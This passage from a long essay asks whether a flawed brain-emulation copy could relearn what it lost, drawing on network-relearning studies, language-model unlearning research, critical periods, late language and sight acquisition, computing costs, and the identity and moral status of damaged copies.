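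Patients seem to recover mainly by using what the injury spared. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes two monkeys that lost the hand area of the motor cortex but regained much of their hand movement within about four months. When researchers later switched off the rest of the motor cortex, the monkeys could still use their hands. They lost the ability again only when the researchers damaged nearby premotor areas, which had already helped control the hand before the first injury. A copy with errors in every region would have errors in these backup circuits too.

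Personal memories come back less readily than language. Electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression by causing a brief seizure, can erase memories of a patient's own life. *Cognitive side-effects of electroconvulsive therapy* reports that the loss persisted in studies lasting at least a year, and describes a later spontaneous return as unlikely. *Persistent Autobiographical Amnesia* (Repetto, Manenti and colleagues, 2007) describes a 47-year-old man who suddenly lost his memory of certain parts of his life but could still learn normally. A year later, he knew only what he had relearned about those parts. His MRI scan was normal, so the memories may still have been in his brain even though he couldn't recall them.

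Relearning also does not necessarily restore knowledge in its old form. *The Dynamic Interplay between Loss of Semantic Memory and Semantic Learning Capacity* mentions a patient who had lost much general knowledge and regained some of it through extensive repetition. The patient may have done this partly by remembering the lessons themselves. Similarly, a copy that studied its original's wedding photographs could describe the wedding correctly without remembering it.

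### Practising some items and recovering others

Retraining a damaged network on part of what it knew can also restore some of the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski discovered this in artificial networks and described it in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986). They trained a network to link 20 written words to arbitrary meanings, then disturbed its weights at random. The network relearned the words faster than it had first learned them. When Hinton and Sejnowski left two words out of the retraining, the network got better at those two as well, even though the other 18 gave no clue to their meanings.

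A year later, Hinton and Plaut, in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, tested this more thoroughly:

1. They built a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and trained it on 100 random pairs of patterns until it knew them perfectly. This took 1,300 passes through the set.
2. They disturbed the weights by training the network on five new pairs for 400 passes, without any practice on the old ones.
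3. They retrained it on some of the original 100 pairs and measured its error on all of them.

At first, the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the pairs they practised, even when they practised only ten.

This happens because the pairs share weights. Suppose a copy finds the French word for "spoon" when the weights of synapses 1 and 2 add up to 10, and the word for "fork" when the weights of synapses 2 and 3 add up to 10. Each weight is 5 in the original, but the copy's weights are 4, 2 and 5, so its total is 6 for "spoon" and 7 for "fork". A teacher corrects the copy on "spoon" only, which raises the first two weights by 2 each. The weights are now 6, 4 and 5, so the total for "spoon" is 10, and the total for "fork" has risen to 9 without any practice on that word.

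Practising one word doesn't always help the other. If the copy's weights had been 1, 6 and 6, the total for "fork" would have started too high, and practising "spoon" would have made it worse. But an error in the shared synapse pushes both totals the same way, so if the synapses' errors are independent and equally large on average, the two totals are off in the same direction two-thirds of the time. Fully relearning one word then removes, on average, a quarter of the squared error in the other.

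The benefit grows with the number of items practised. For a network with no hidden units that has learned 100 items, Hinton and Plaut's formula gives the following results at the start of retraining.

| Items practised | Improvement in each unpractised item, compared with each practised one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 50 | 94% |

Hinton and Plaut compare this to an out-of-focus camera. A photographer with a sharp picture and a blurred picture of the same scene can work out what the blur does and remove it from every other picture. Similarly, a few things that a copy's family knew for certain might help to correct things that the family didn't know.

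### How far the free lunch goes

The effect weakens as retraining continues. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, worked out how much of it lasts. They added random errors to the weights of a simple linear network, which makes their result unusually relevant to scanning. If the network has *n* weights and relearns *m* items, the error in each of the other items falls, on average, by this share:

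m / n

Relearning some items can correct only as many independent combinations of a neuron's weights as there are items practised, and the other errors in the weights remain. If a neuron has 100 weights, relearning 90 of its 100 items therefore removes 90 per cent of the error in the other ten. With 1,000 weights, relearning the same 90 items removes only 9 per cent.

Cortical neurons have thousands of synapses, so a few weeks of French would probably do little to restore the original's other memories. Years of varied practice might restore more, but only memories that share synapses with what the copy practised. Stone and Jupp joke that relearning to ride a unicycle could improve your French if the same neurons stored both. But Hinton and Plaut found that networks trained for long enough tend to store unrelated items in different units, and brains use partly different regions for cycling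 and French.

Some of the improvement in such experiments comes from ordinary generalisation rather than recovery of old knowledge. Someone who practises French verbs will get better at verbs she has never seen, because French verbs follow patterns. Atkins and Murre separated the two effects in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998). In networks with hidden units, unpractised items recovered even when there was no pattern to generalise from. The amount of recovery depended on how far the weights moved back towards their old values.

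There is some evidence of true recovery in people. In an experiment that Stone and Jupp describe, volunteers learned where the letters were on an unusual keyboard, partly forgot, and then relearned some of the positions. They also got better at the positions they hadn't practised again. Another study did not find this effect.

### Language models that had supposedly forgotten

Much larger networks show the same thing. AI developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private information from a language model by training it to stop giving the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained such models on some of the removed facts. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other removed facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining.

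So a network can fail every question on a subject and still hold most of the answers. But the removal methods changed the weights only enough to suppress those answers. A scan would alter every weight in the brain at random, which is harder to reverse.

Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) used this difference to make removal more permanent. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, they trained a model to suppress the unwanted material, added noise to a copy of that model's weights, and trained the noisy copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. With enough noise, teaching the material to this copy was as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen it. Large random errors can therefore remove a damaged network's advantage in relearning. At this setting, the procedure took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch, so starting from the damaged weights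 saved fairly little computing.

The results for pruned models are much more hopeful. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), engineers at Nvidia cut a model with 15 billion weights down to 8 billion and to 4 billion, then restored the smaller models' abilities with less than 3 per cent of the original training data. If an emulated brain did as well, it would need less than four months to regain a skill that had taken ten years to learn.

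An emulation with scanning errors probably wouldn't recover as well as the pruned language model did. The engineers measured which parts of the model mattered least and removed those, while a scan makes errors in important and unimportant synapses alike. They also trained the smaller model to match the intact model's full pattern of responses to every word. An emulation couldn't be trained this way after a destructive scan, because the intact brain would no longer exist.

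### When the advantage runs out

Starting close to the right weights doesn't guarantee much faster learning. Suppose each practice session removes a tenth of the remaining error. A learner who starts with 100 per cent error needs 44 sessions to get below 1 per cent. One who starts with 50 per cent needs 38, only 14 per cent fewer. The saving is small because most of the sessions go towards removing the last part of the error, which both learners have to do.

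A damaged network has a larger advantage in abilities that tolerate some error. To get its error below 20 per cent, a new network needs 16 sessions and a damaged one needs 9, so the saving rises to 44 per cent. A copy might therefore regain ordinary conversation fairly soon but need nearly as long as the original did to play a concerto at concert standard.

Real learning is less smooth than in this example. Beginners often make little progress for a long time, until they can hear separate words or read a position on a chessboard. If wrong weights leave these basic skills usable, the copy could skip the slowest stage, and its savings would be much larger than in the example. The pruned models' quick recovery suggests that something like this can happen.

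Damage can also limit what practice achieves. Chang and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants*, trained a network to repeat words through two pathways. The left pathway had twice as many units as the right, because most people rely more on the left side of the brain for language. They then removed half the units in one layer of the left pathway, added noise to that layer's remaining connections, and gave the network 100,000 more words to practise. At first the network could repeat hardly anything, but it slowly improved before levelling off below its old performance. It recovered better after milder damage and worse after severe damage. When the researchers damaged the right pathway instead, the network recovered well at every level of damage.

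Chang and Lambon Ralph attributed the lasting deficits to the network having too few units left. A copy with wrong weights would still have all its neurons, so its recovery might not be limited in the same way. If its learning rules worked, which is far from certain, it could in principle relearn any skill that someone could teach it, even if relearning took almost as long as learning from scratch.

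No one knows how much less training the copy would need than a new network if its weights had errors of about 50 per cent. Researchers could get a first estimate by adding errors of different sizes to a language model's weights and recording how much training each version needed to recover without help from the intact model.

### Tuning the copy to recordings

Recalibration could spare the copy some of this relearning. It worked well in a model of the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits. They didn't know the properties of its cells or the strength of each type of connection, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion in films, with cells of the same type sharing the same values. The simulated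 neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies, although the training had not used those recordings.

As with the fly's compass, this worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for. For most of the human brain, modellers would need recordings of the original brain's activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how many neurons modellers would have to record. They used an artificial "teacher" network to represent the brain and a "student" with the same synaptic weights but unknown cell properties. Despite the shared weights, the student often behaved quite differently from the teacher. But when they fitted the student to the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student's other neurons usually matched the teacher's too. The number of recorded neurons they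 needed depended much more on the complexity of the teacher's activity than on how many neurons it had.

This is encouraging for recalibration, because neuroscientists can already record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. However, the student started with the teacher's exact weights. If every human neuron has one unknown gain and one unknown threshold, a modeller has to find about 170 billion values, plus another 100 trillion if the weights are wrong too. Refitting about 30 gains usually failed to repair a fly's compass when its synapses were slightly wrong, and a small sample of recordings may not be enough to correct errors in individual human synapses either.

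Zanichelli and colleagues add that many sets of values often fit passive recordings equally well. To choose between them, researchers would need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and watch how the others respond. They can do this in worms and flies, but for a human original they would have to do it safely, on a very large scale, and before she died.

### Restoring a person or training an imitation

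Other proposals rely less on scans and more on what people do. One is *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* by Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and psychology (AUNN is his name for a type of neural network). He would train one large model on every available kind of brain data from many people. The model would learn to reproduce the detailed data for each region, and the regions together would have to produce the right brain waves, brain scans and even personality and IQ scores. Engineers would then adapt the model to one person using her own test results and recordings, and scan only the most informative parts of her brain. They would need to scan less if the general model were better.

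Branwen argues that this could work because people are so alike. Our brains grow from nearly identical genomes and learn about the same world, and he estimates that two people differ by a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history".

A similar plan, sometimes called "lo-fi uploading", starts with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors. Engineers would train a network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved exactly like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. Supporters think this would avoid most of the unsolved problems in neuroscience.

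Both plans might produce a fluent, likeable copy with the right accent and sense of humour, but they are much less likely to restore her memories. Her personal history may fit into a few megabytes, but brain waves and IQ scores don't contain it, so it would have to come from the scanned regions, where the weight errors are. A general model would fill any gaps with plausible inventions, like the language model trained on a diary. Similarly, if the original mouse had learned to fear a smell but never encountered it on camera, the virtual mouse could not learn that fear from the recordings.

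*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives some evidence for this worry. When Lee and colleagues trained a new network on another model's outputs, it learned the behaviour in those outputs but not the hidden abilities that the first model had stopped showing.

Whether tuning restores the original or imitates her depends partly on how many values the engineers adjust. Suppose they recalibrate 1,000 gains, setting each to one of about 1,000 levels. At 10 bits each, the gains can hold 10,000 bits, or about 200 words of plain text. If the copy then describes the original's childhood in detail, the details must have come from the scan, because the gains couldn't hold them. But if the engineers adjust billions of weights to fit thousands of hours of the original's recorded conversation, the details could easily have come from the recordings.

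The original could help settle the matter before the scan by writing down several hundred things that only she knows, such as what she hid under the floorboards at age nine, and sealing the list. The engineers would tune or retrain the copy without the list, as Deeb and Roger kept some facts out of their retraining. They could then question the copy about the list's contents. If it answered far more questions correctly than a model trained on the same recordings without her scan, some of her memories would have survived.

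## How a copy that had to learn again would develop

A copy that answered every question on the sealed list would have little to relearn. It would continue from the moment of the scan, get used to its new body and keep learning at an adult's pace.

A damaged copy would be more like a patient in rehabilitation. If it still understood speech, a therapist could tell it what to practise, and it could tell the therapist what it found hard. If a course of therapy made the copy worse, the therapist could restore a version saved before the course began. How long recovery took would depend on savings (how much faster a skill is relearned than it was first learned), which nobody has measured for errors like these.

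An untrained copy would not know any words, so it could not follow a therapist's instructions, and someone would have to raise it. Unlike Turing's child machine, it would have to learn with an adult's wiring, and perhaps an adult's limits on learning.

### Why early learning is hard to repeat

A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience shapes a brain circuit far more readily than it can later, often permanently. The best-studied example is in the visual cortex. If a young mammal can't see through one eye for a while, the cortex stops responding properly to that eye, and the loss persists after the eye can see again. In mice, this period peaks about 28 days after birth and ends by days 35 to 40, according to *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*. It lasts longer in cats and primates. People have similar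 periods for learning language and musical pitch. Adults keep learning after these periods end, but their brains reorganise their structure much less, according to *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action*.

The critical period in the visual cortex opens when a class of fast-firing inhibitory neurons matures. Several later changes help to close it, including the growth of perineuronal nets, which are meshes of protein and sugar chains that wrap around neurons. Animals raised in darkness do not develop these nets in the visual cortex. *The Role of Perineuronal Nets in Physiology and Disease* describes how breaking down a main ingredient of the nets in adult rats let the cortex shift its responses from one eye to the other again. Myelin, the insulation around long nerve fibres, also carries proteins that stop neurons from growing new branches. *Myelin dysfunction in autism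 spectrum disorder* cites experiments in which deleting a receptor for these proteins kept the critical period open for longer.

Astrocytes, cells that support neurons, also seem to play a part. Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, compared mice raised in normal light with mice raised in darkness. Around the time the mice opened their eyes, light increased a stress hormone in their blood, and the hormone's receptor switched on a large set of genes in astrocytes. When the researchers deleted this receptor from the astrocytes, the cells stayed smaller and extended fewer fine branches among the neurons. The team concluded that the hormone signal limits plasticity and may help close the critical period.

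A scanned adult brain would have all of these brakes, but programmers could leave them out of the emulation. That might suit an untrained learner, which has no memories to protect. It would be riskier for a damaged copy of an adult brain, because perineuronal nets also stabilise what the brain has stored. *Orchestrating the Matrix* cites experiments in which removing the nets disturbed animals' spatial maps and fear memories. A copy that still had half of its French might lose that half while relearning the rest.

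Releasing the brakes on plasticity would also probably not be enough to make an adult brain learn like an infant's. The rats regained one kind of plasticity in one part of the cortex, but they did not regain the synapses they had pruned while growing up. The copy would not regain its pruned synapses either.

### Learning a first language late

Some people born deaf into hearing families who did not sign had to learn their first language after early childhood, because they had not met one they could perceive until then. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* (Miles, Hatrak and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 such adults with 17 people who had learned American Sign Language (ASL) from birth. The 11 had started learning ASL between the ages of 9 and 21 and had used it for 8 to 35 years.

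The participants described drawings of simple events, such as a girl eating a cookie. ASL's basic word order is subject, verb, object, as in English. When the native signers mentioned all three, they always signed "girl eat cookie". The late learners used several orders, and the same person could switch between them. One signed "cookie eat girl" for this drawing but "boy read book" for another.

Examples didn't help the late learners much. Between drawings, the participants watched and repeated model sentences with a particular structure. The native signers then used that structure in 80.5 per cent of their own descriptions, while the late learners used it in only 31.8 per cent.

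Late learners pick up vocabulary quickly, so an untrained copy might soon know hundreds of words but never learn to combine them reliably. That would be a serious handicap, because word order is sometimes the only clue to who did what to whom. Late learners don't seem to have this difficulty with everything they learn. In another study, these participants and others like them estimated quantities about as well as people who had signed from birth.

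The late learners differ from an untrained copy in ways that make it hard to tell which would do better. Nine of the eleven grew up outside the United States with little or no schooling or special help, which may have held them back in other ways. Their brains had also developed without a language. In *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure*, Cheng, Roth and colleagues (2023) found that people with this kind of childhood have structural differences in the brain's language regions as adults. A copy's original would normally have heard or seen language from birth, so the copy would inherit language regions that had developed normally. But the copy would lack the knowledge that the late learners had gained in childhood by learning how people and objects behave and, in most cases, by communicating with their families through gestures.

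### Seeing for the first time at ten

Children who were born blind and gain their sight years later show a similar mixture of success and failure. Gupta, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Early Visual Experience in Cross‐Signal Dependency Detection*, tested 15 people in India who were born blind and had eye surgery between the ages of 8 and 16. At least three years after surgery, the participants watched two flashing discs and decided which flashed more in time with a surrounding ring or a series of beeps. They were right 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.6 per cent for people with normal sight who saw blurred versions of the display. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

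This kind of learning may take longer than a month. The researchers also tested 12 other children before surgery and during the month after it, and these children did not clearly improve. The long-term group did better, although it was made up of different children.

Other visual abilities recover less well. In earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues review, people who gained sight late could see movement and use it to pick out objects, but they had lasting trouble seeing fine detail and recognising faces.

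Old wiring can also interfere with new learning. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* describes 14 people who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery later, on average about 14 years before the tests. Sounds still weakened the first response of their visual cortex to what they saw. The researchers suggest that connections formed during blindness had survived alongside the normal visual ones. An untrained copy would have several decades of old connections with the wrong weights, and some might interfere in the same way.

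A copy that learned to see late might be at a disadvantage if it skipped the blurry early stage of normal vision, but this would be easy to avoid. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over the following months. People who gain sight at ten miss most of this stage. To find out whether it is useful, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained artificial networks to recognise objects. Some networks saw sharp colour pictures throughout, while others saw blurry grey pictures for the first half of their training and sharp colour ones for the second. The researchers then tested them on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks that had started with blurry grey pictures relied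 much more on overall shape, as people do.

*Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (2025), by part of the same team, tested whether it helps to learn more slowly with age. Reducing the networks' learning rate halfway through training, to imitate the end of a critical period, improved accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, less than starting with degraded pictures did. The teachers of an untrained copy could easily blur its first pictures to reproduce this part of infancy, even if they could not give it an infant's wiring. But these networks are much simpler than a visual cortex, and nobody has shown that blurring would help a person who gains sight late.

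### A body, a home and company

Bostrom wanted to give an artificial mind cameras, microphones and robot limbs so that it could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and the objects around it. An untrained copy would need all of these too.

A robot body would be adequate for a copy that ran at the speed of a living brain, but useless for a much faster one. To a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, a cup that took half a second to fall to the floor would seem to take more than eight minutes. Hanson calculates that the natural body for such a copy would be about a millimetre tall. A fast copy would therefore have to grow up in a virtual world, where things fall, break and splash at a speed that matches its thinking.

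Other people are harder to supply than objects. Hanson expects emulations to enjoy spectacular virtual surroundings, but thinks filling them with intelligent characters would usually cost too much. An adult at leisure might not mind the lack of company, but a child needs someone who answers when it babbles. The late learners of ASL show that loving company is not enough if nobody shares a full language with the child.

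Human teachers could not keep up with a pupil running at 1,000 times human speed, which would wait almost 17 minutes for a reply that took one second. The teachers could slow the pupil down to human speed for lessons and speed it up for sleep and solitary play, but lessons would then take up most of the time. Over 20 subjective years, four hours of human company a day would take 3.3 years of real time, while the other 20 hours of each day would take only six days in total.

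Emulations running at the pupil's speed could teach it without these delays, but they would have to be nearby. At 1,000 times human speed, a reaction time of a tenth of a second shrinks to a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres. A signal must go there and back in that time, so the teacher could be at most 15 kilometres away, the limit Hanson gives. The teachers would also have to be faithful copies. The first untrained learner might have to grow up at close to human speed, because no faithful copy would exist yet to teach it.

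### How long it would take, and how many chips

Twenty subjective years take 7.3 days at 1,000 times human speed, because 20 years is 7,305 days. Whether anyone could afford this depends on how much computing a copy needs. A rough estimate from 2026 puts it at 10,000 to 40,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, for one copy running at human speed. With 20,000 chips, an upbringing of 20 years would take:

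20,000 chips × 20 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 3.5 billion chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $7 billion.

Running the copy faster does not reduce the amount of calculation, because the computer still has to simulate every moment of the 20 years. Hanson likewise expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed. In the 2026 estimate, however, the number of chips depends on how much memory the synapses need, so at human speed the processors would be idle much of the time. The same chips might run the copy up to five times faster, which would reduce how long they are needed. Beyond that, doubling the speed would take twice as many chips for half as long.

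| Speed | Time for 20 subjective years | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 20 years | 20,000 | 3.5 billion |
| 5 times faster | 4 years | 20,000 | 0.7 billion |
| 1,000 times faster | 7.3 days | 4 million | 0.7 billion |

The last row is hypothetical. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the chips must exchange signals after each step. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have a ten-millionth of a second for each step, but a single message between today's chips takes about ten times as long.

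If two emulated adults taught the learner and kept it company all the time, the total computing needed would triple. Rehabilitating a damaged adult with two years of therapy would take a tenth of the computing of a full upbringing, and the therapists could be human if the copy ran at human speed.

All these figures could be wrong by a large factor. Nobody knows how detailed the model of each neuron has to be, and the more detailed of two common kinds of model takes about 100 times as much computing as the simpler one. The estimate also assumes that the computer can skip a synapse whenever no signal is passing through it. This could speed up the simulation by 10 to 50 times, but nobody has measured the gain on a network of this size. The middle figure of 20,000 chips also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Nobody has tested this in a realistic brain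 simulation, and a copy that is still learning might need those synapses later. Keeping them all would take about 40,000 chips.

Existing simulations are far slower than this. One from 2024, with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, ran at about 1/120 of human speed. At that rate, a 20-year upbringing would take about 2,400 years.

### One upbringing, many copies

Spending billions of dollars on an education might be necessary only once, because duplicates could load the trained learner's synaptic weights, as Bostrom noted in 1997. He added that it might be possible to combine the best parts of several minds, if their parts were standardised enough.

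Suppose an untrained learner took 0.7 billion chip-hours to grow up, and its owners then made a million duplicates. Divided among the duplicates, that would be 700 chip-hours each, about as much as one would use in two minutes of ordinary running.

Learned weights can be reused only in duplicates of the same scan, because weights suit the wiring they developed in. In the fly compass experiments, networks trained on one fly's wiring failed on another's. A company that wanted a million workers could raise one learner and duplicate it. But if a thousand people wanted to live on as copies, and each copy had lost its learning, each would need its own upbringing.

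Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be young people who learn better. This order makes sense if copies keep their skills, as he assumes. If scanning erased those skills, career experience would not make someone a better candidate, and ability to learn would matter from the start.

He also expects emulated children to be rare, because one well-trained emulation can supply any number of workers. The few who had a childhood would be something like celebrities, since many later copies would know the details of their lives. Employers want reliable workers, but variety would be useful in training, because an employer could train several copies in different ways and duplicate the best one. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of ten trainees would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred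 about 2.5. If the copies started as untrained learners, each trainee would need a whole upbringing.

MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) reports his view that most emulations would be adult copies of the best few hundred humans, near the age at which people are most productive. Most would also be made for a task and ended or retired within hours, so they would have little chance to learn from their work.

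Emulations would age even though their hardware could be replaced. Hanson thinks that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible with experience. He estimates an emulation's useful career at perhaps a subjective century in the interview, and at up to a few centuries in his book. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks of real time. Old emulations would then retire to a slower speed, which costs very little, and younger copies would replace them.

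Nobody knows how much of an old brain's inflexibility lies in its weights and how much in its wiring and chemistry. If it is mostly in the wiring, an untrained learner made from a scan of an eighty-year-old would already have trouble learning on its first day.

The main objection to raising one learner and duplicating it is that any faults in its upbringing would be duplicated too. If its teachers gave it a prejudice, a false belief about medicine or a fear of being alone, every copy would start with it. The copies would also be poor at catching one another's mistakes. If three doctors each miss an illness one time in ten, make their mistakes independently and go with the majority, they will miss it only 2.8 per cent of the time. Three recent duplicates of one such doctor would tend to miss it in the same patients, so a vote would hardly help.

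Duplicates would at least be easier to correct than a million separate people, since a fix that worked on one would often work on all of them. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so teachers could also return to a copy saved before a fault arose. But the learner would lose everything it had learned since then, and a fault from early childhood might not show until middle age. Raising ten learners separately with different teachers would make it less likely that they all had the same fault, but it would cost ten times as much, and all ten would still share the errors of the original scan.

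## Who an imperfect copy would be, and what it would be owed

Someone who pays for a scan in the hope of living on wants the copy to be her, not just to be capable. If the scan preserved nothing she had learned, and teachers then spent 20 years turning the copy into a fluent and skilled adult, she might have survived, or the teachers might have raised a different person with a copy of her brain.

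### Whether the copy is still the original

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On bodily accounts, a person survives as long as her living body or enough of her brain does. Scanning cuts the brain into slices, so on these accounts the original dies and the copy is someone new, however accurate it is. A thought experiment that Bernard Williams published in 1970 supports this kind of account. In it, a surgeon tells you that he will torture you tomorrow but will erase all your memories first. Most people would still be afraid, so they seem to expect to feel the pain even without their memories.

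On psychological accounts, a person continues if her mind does. Derek Parfit gave a precise version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone today is connected to someone in the past if she remembers that person's experiences, carries out her intentions, or still has her beliefs, desires and character. The connection is strong if it includes at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. A person continues through an overlapping chain of strong connections, so a woman of eighty can be the same person as a girl whose life she hardly remembers.

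A scan is a single link in this chain, so the copy would have to keep about half of the connections in that one step. Someone with dementia who loses 60 per cent of their connections over ten years loses very little on any one day, so the chain does not break. A copy that lost the same 60 per cent in the scan would be a different person, even though the two might end up in much the same condition. Parfit accepted that no exact threshold could be right.

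Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose engineers start two perfect copies from one scan of a woman's brain. The copies are two people, so they can't both be her, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet it would be strange to say that she has died because the procedure worked twice. Parfit thought she should care about the psychological connections themselves, which both copies can have to a greater or lesser degree.

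| Account | Slight errors | Memories lost, character intact | Untrained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else |
| Psychological continuity | The original | Depends on how much character counts | Someone else |
| Parfit on what matters | Nearly all of it survives | Some of it survives | Almost none survives |

The middle column is the hardest to settle. John Locke tied identity to memory, so he would have called a copy that remembered nothing of the original's life a new person, even if it had her temper and sense of humour. Derek Parfit counted character as well, but nobody knows how to weigh it against memory.

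A copy that began as an untrained learner would be more like the original's identical twin. It might share her temperament, but few people would expect to survive death by having a twin. Teaching it her life story would not obviously help, because it would know that story only as someone who had read her biography would. But if memories are stored in the connections between neurons, as Ryan's experiments on mice suggest, therapists who restored the copy's recall might be bringing her back.

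Many people who write about emulation assume a psychological account of identity. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that an emulation could survive as the original the way a patient survives a coma. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes for the sake of argument that emulations keep the original's identity even when there are several.

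Asking the copy whether the original person had survived would not settle the question, because a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about uploading would say yes either way. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, quotes a respondent who pointed out that such a copy would be enthusiastic too.

### A copy that fails every test could still suffer

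Even if the copy is not the original, it may be somebody with interests of its own, and those interests don't depend on what it can do. Newborns and people with advanced dementia feel pain, even though they would fail almost any test of skill.

A bad scan could easily leave a copy able to suffer but unable to say so. Pain and fear depend heavily on innate circuits, which would be the easiest to preserve or repair, whereas speech depends on learning.

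Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, made by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her activity is so incoherent that she hardly has beliefs or desires. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and for about another million years before she thinks clearly. Bradley and Saad count confusion and mental impairment among the ways she suffers. They add that many of her brain states would lie far outside the normal human range, so neuroscientists might not recognise her pain.

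As in Emma's invented story, engineers who recalibrated a damaged copy would be experimenting on something that might already be conscious. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a rule for such cases, called the principle of assuming the most. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg wants people to treat every emulation as though it might think and feel just as the original did. Engineers who followed this rule would treat a silent copy like a patient who may be awake but unable to move. The rule is less useful when resources are short, because it gives no way to choose between a copy that is probably conscious and one that probably isn't.

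Some philosophers base moral status on more than the capacity to suffer. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes a view on which higher capacities give human beings a special dignity, and some AI systems may share that dignity because they seem to have those capacities. An untrained copy would have few of them, so on this view it might have lower moral status than the adult it came from.

Bostrom and Shulman mention several ideas that would raise its standing:

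- **Potential.** Shelly Kagan holds that a human baby has a higher status because of what it can become.
- **Near misses.** Kagan also gives severely disabled people a higher status than animals with similar minds, because the process that produced them could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. A slightly better scan might likewise have produced a competent copy.
- **Relationships.** Mary Ann Warren thinks that babies and pets gain status from their relationships with people. A copy might gain it from the original's family.

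The argument from potential depends on how close the copy is to realising its potential. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a boulder would not count as a potential superintelligence just because some technology could turn it into one. An untrained copy has much the same potential as a baby if its learning rules work and its upbringing is funded. A copy that can't learn has much less, unless someone is about to repair it.

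A copy should not have lower moral status just because it is software. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if two minds have the same functions and experiences, what they are made of and how they came to exist should not affect their moral status. If a stroke patient deserves full moral consideration, so does a copy with the same impairments and experiences.

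### What to do with a copy that went wrong

Sandberg told Live Science that people would have a duty to look after brain-damaged emulations. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he reasons that if it would be wrong to switch off a human in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the copy. He worries that this duty could leave the world with many emulated "patients" who use a lot of computing power and have no realistic hope of a cure.

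Running one copy at human speed could cost $7 billion over 20 years, or about $350 million a year. But doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from patients who can't recover, so Sandberg's comparison doesn't require running every failed copy forever.

Engineers could also pause a copy, which doctors can't do with a patient. At 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, a record of its synapses would take up about two petabytes, or roughly a hundred large hard disks. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing today's most advanced AI systems so that people can later revive them and give them better lives, and suggest that about 0.1 per cent of the budget for running them might be reasonable to spend on this. For a copy, 0.1 per cent would be $350,000 a year.

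Sandberg is unsure whether scientists may pause a damaged copy and store it while they try to make a better one. Pausing seems right if the copy is in distress or nobody can tell how it feels, because it stops any suffering and leaves a later cure possible. Pausing is harder to justify if the damaged copy enjoys its life, because everyone it knew might be dead if engineers woke it a century later.

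Engineers might run a hundred faulty versions of one scan before they got a good one. Bradley and Saad argue that a pleasant life for a later emulation can't make up for harm to an earlier one, just as a thief can't repay his victim by giving a present to a stranger. This is convincing if the faulty versions were different people from the later one. If each was the original in a damaged state, the last version might look back on them as a patient looks back on a series of painful operations. According to the 2025 survey, some supporters of emulation think that every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it would be a death.

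### Who decides for the copy

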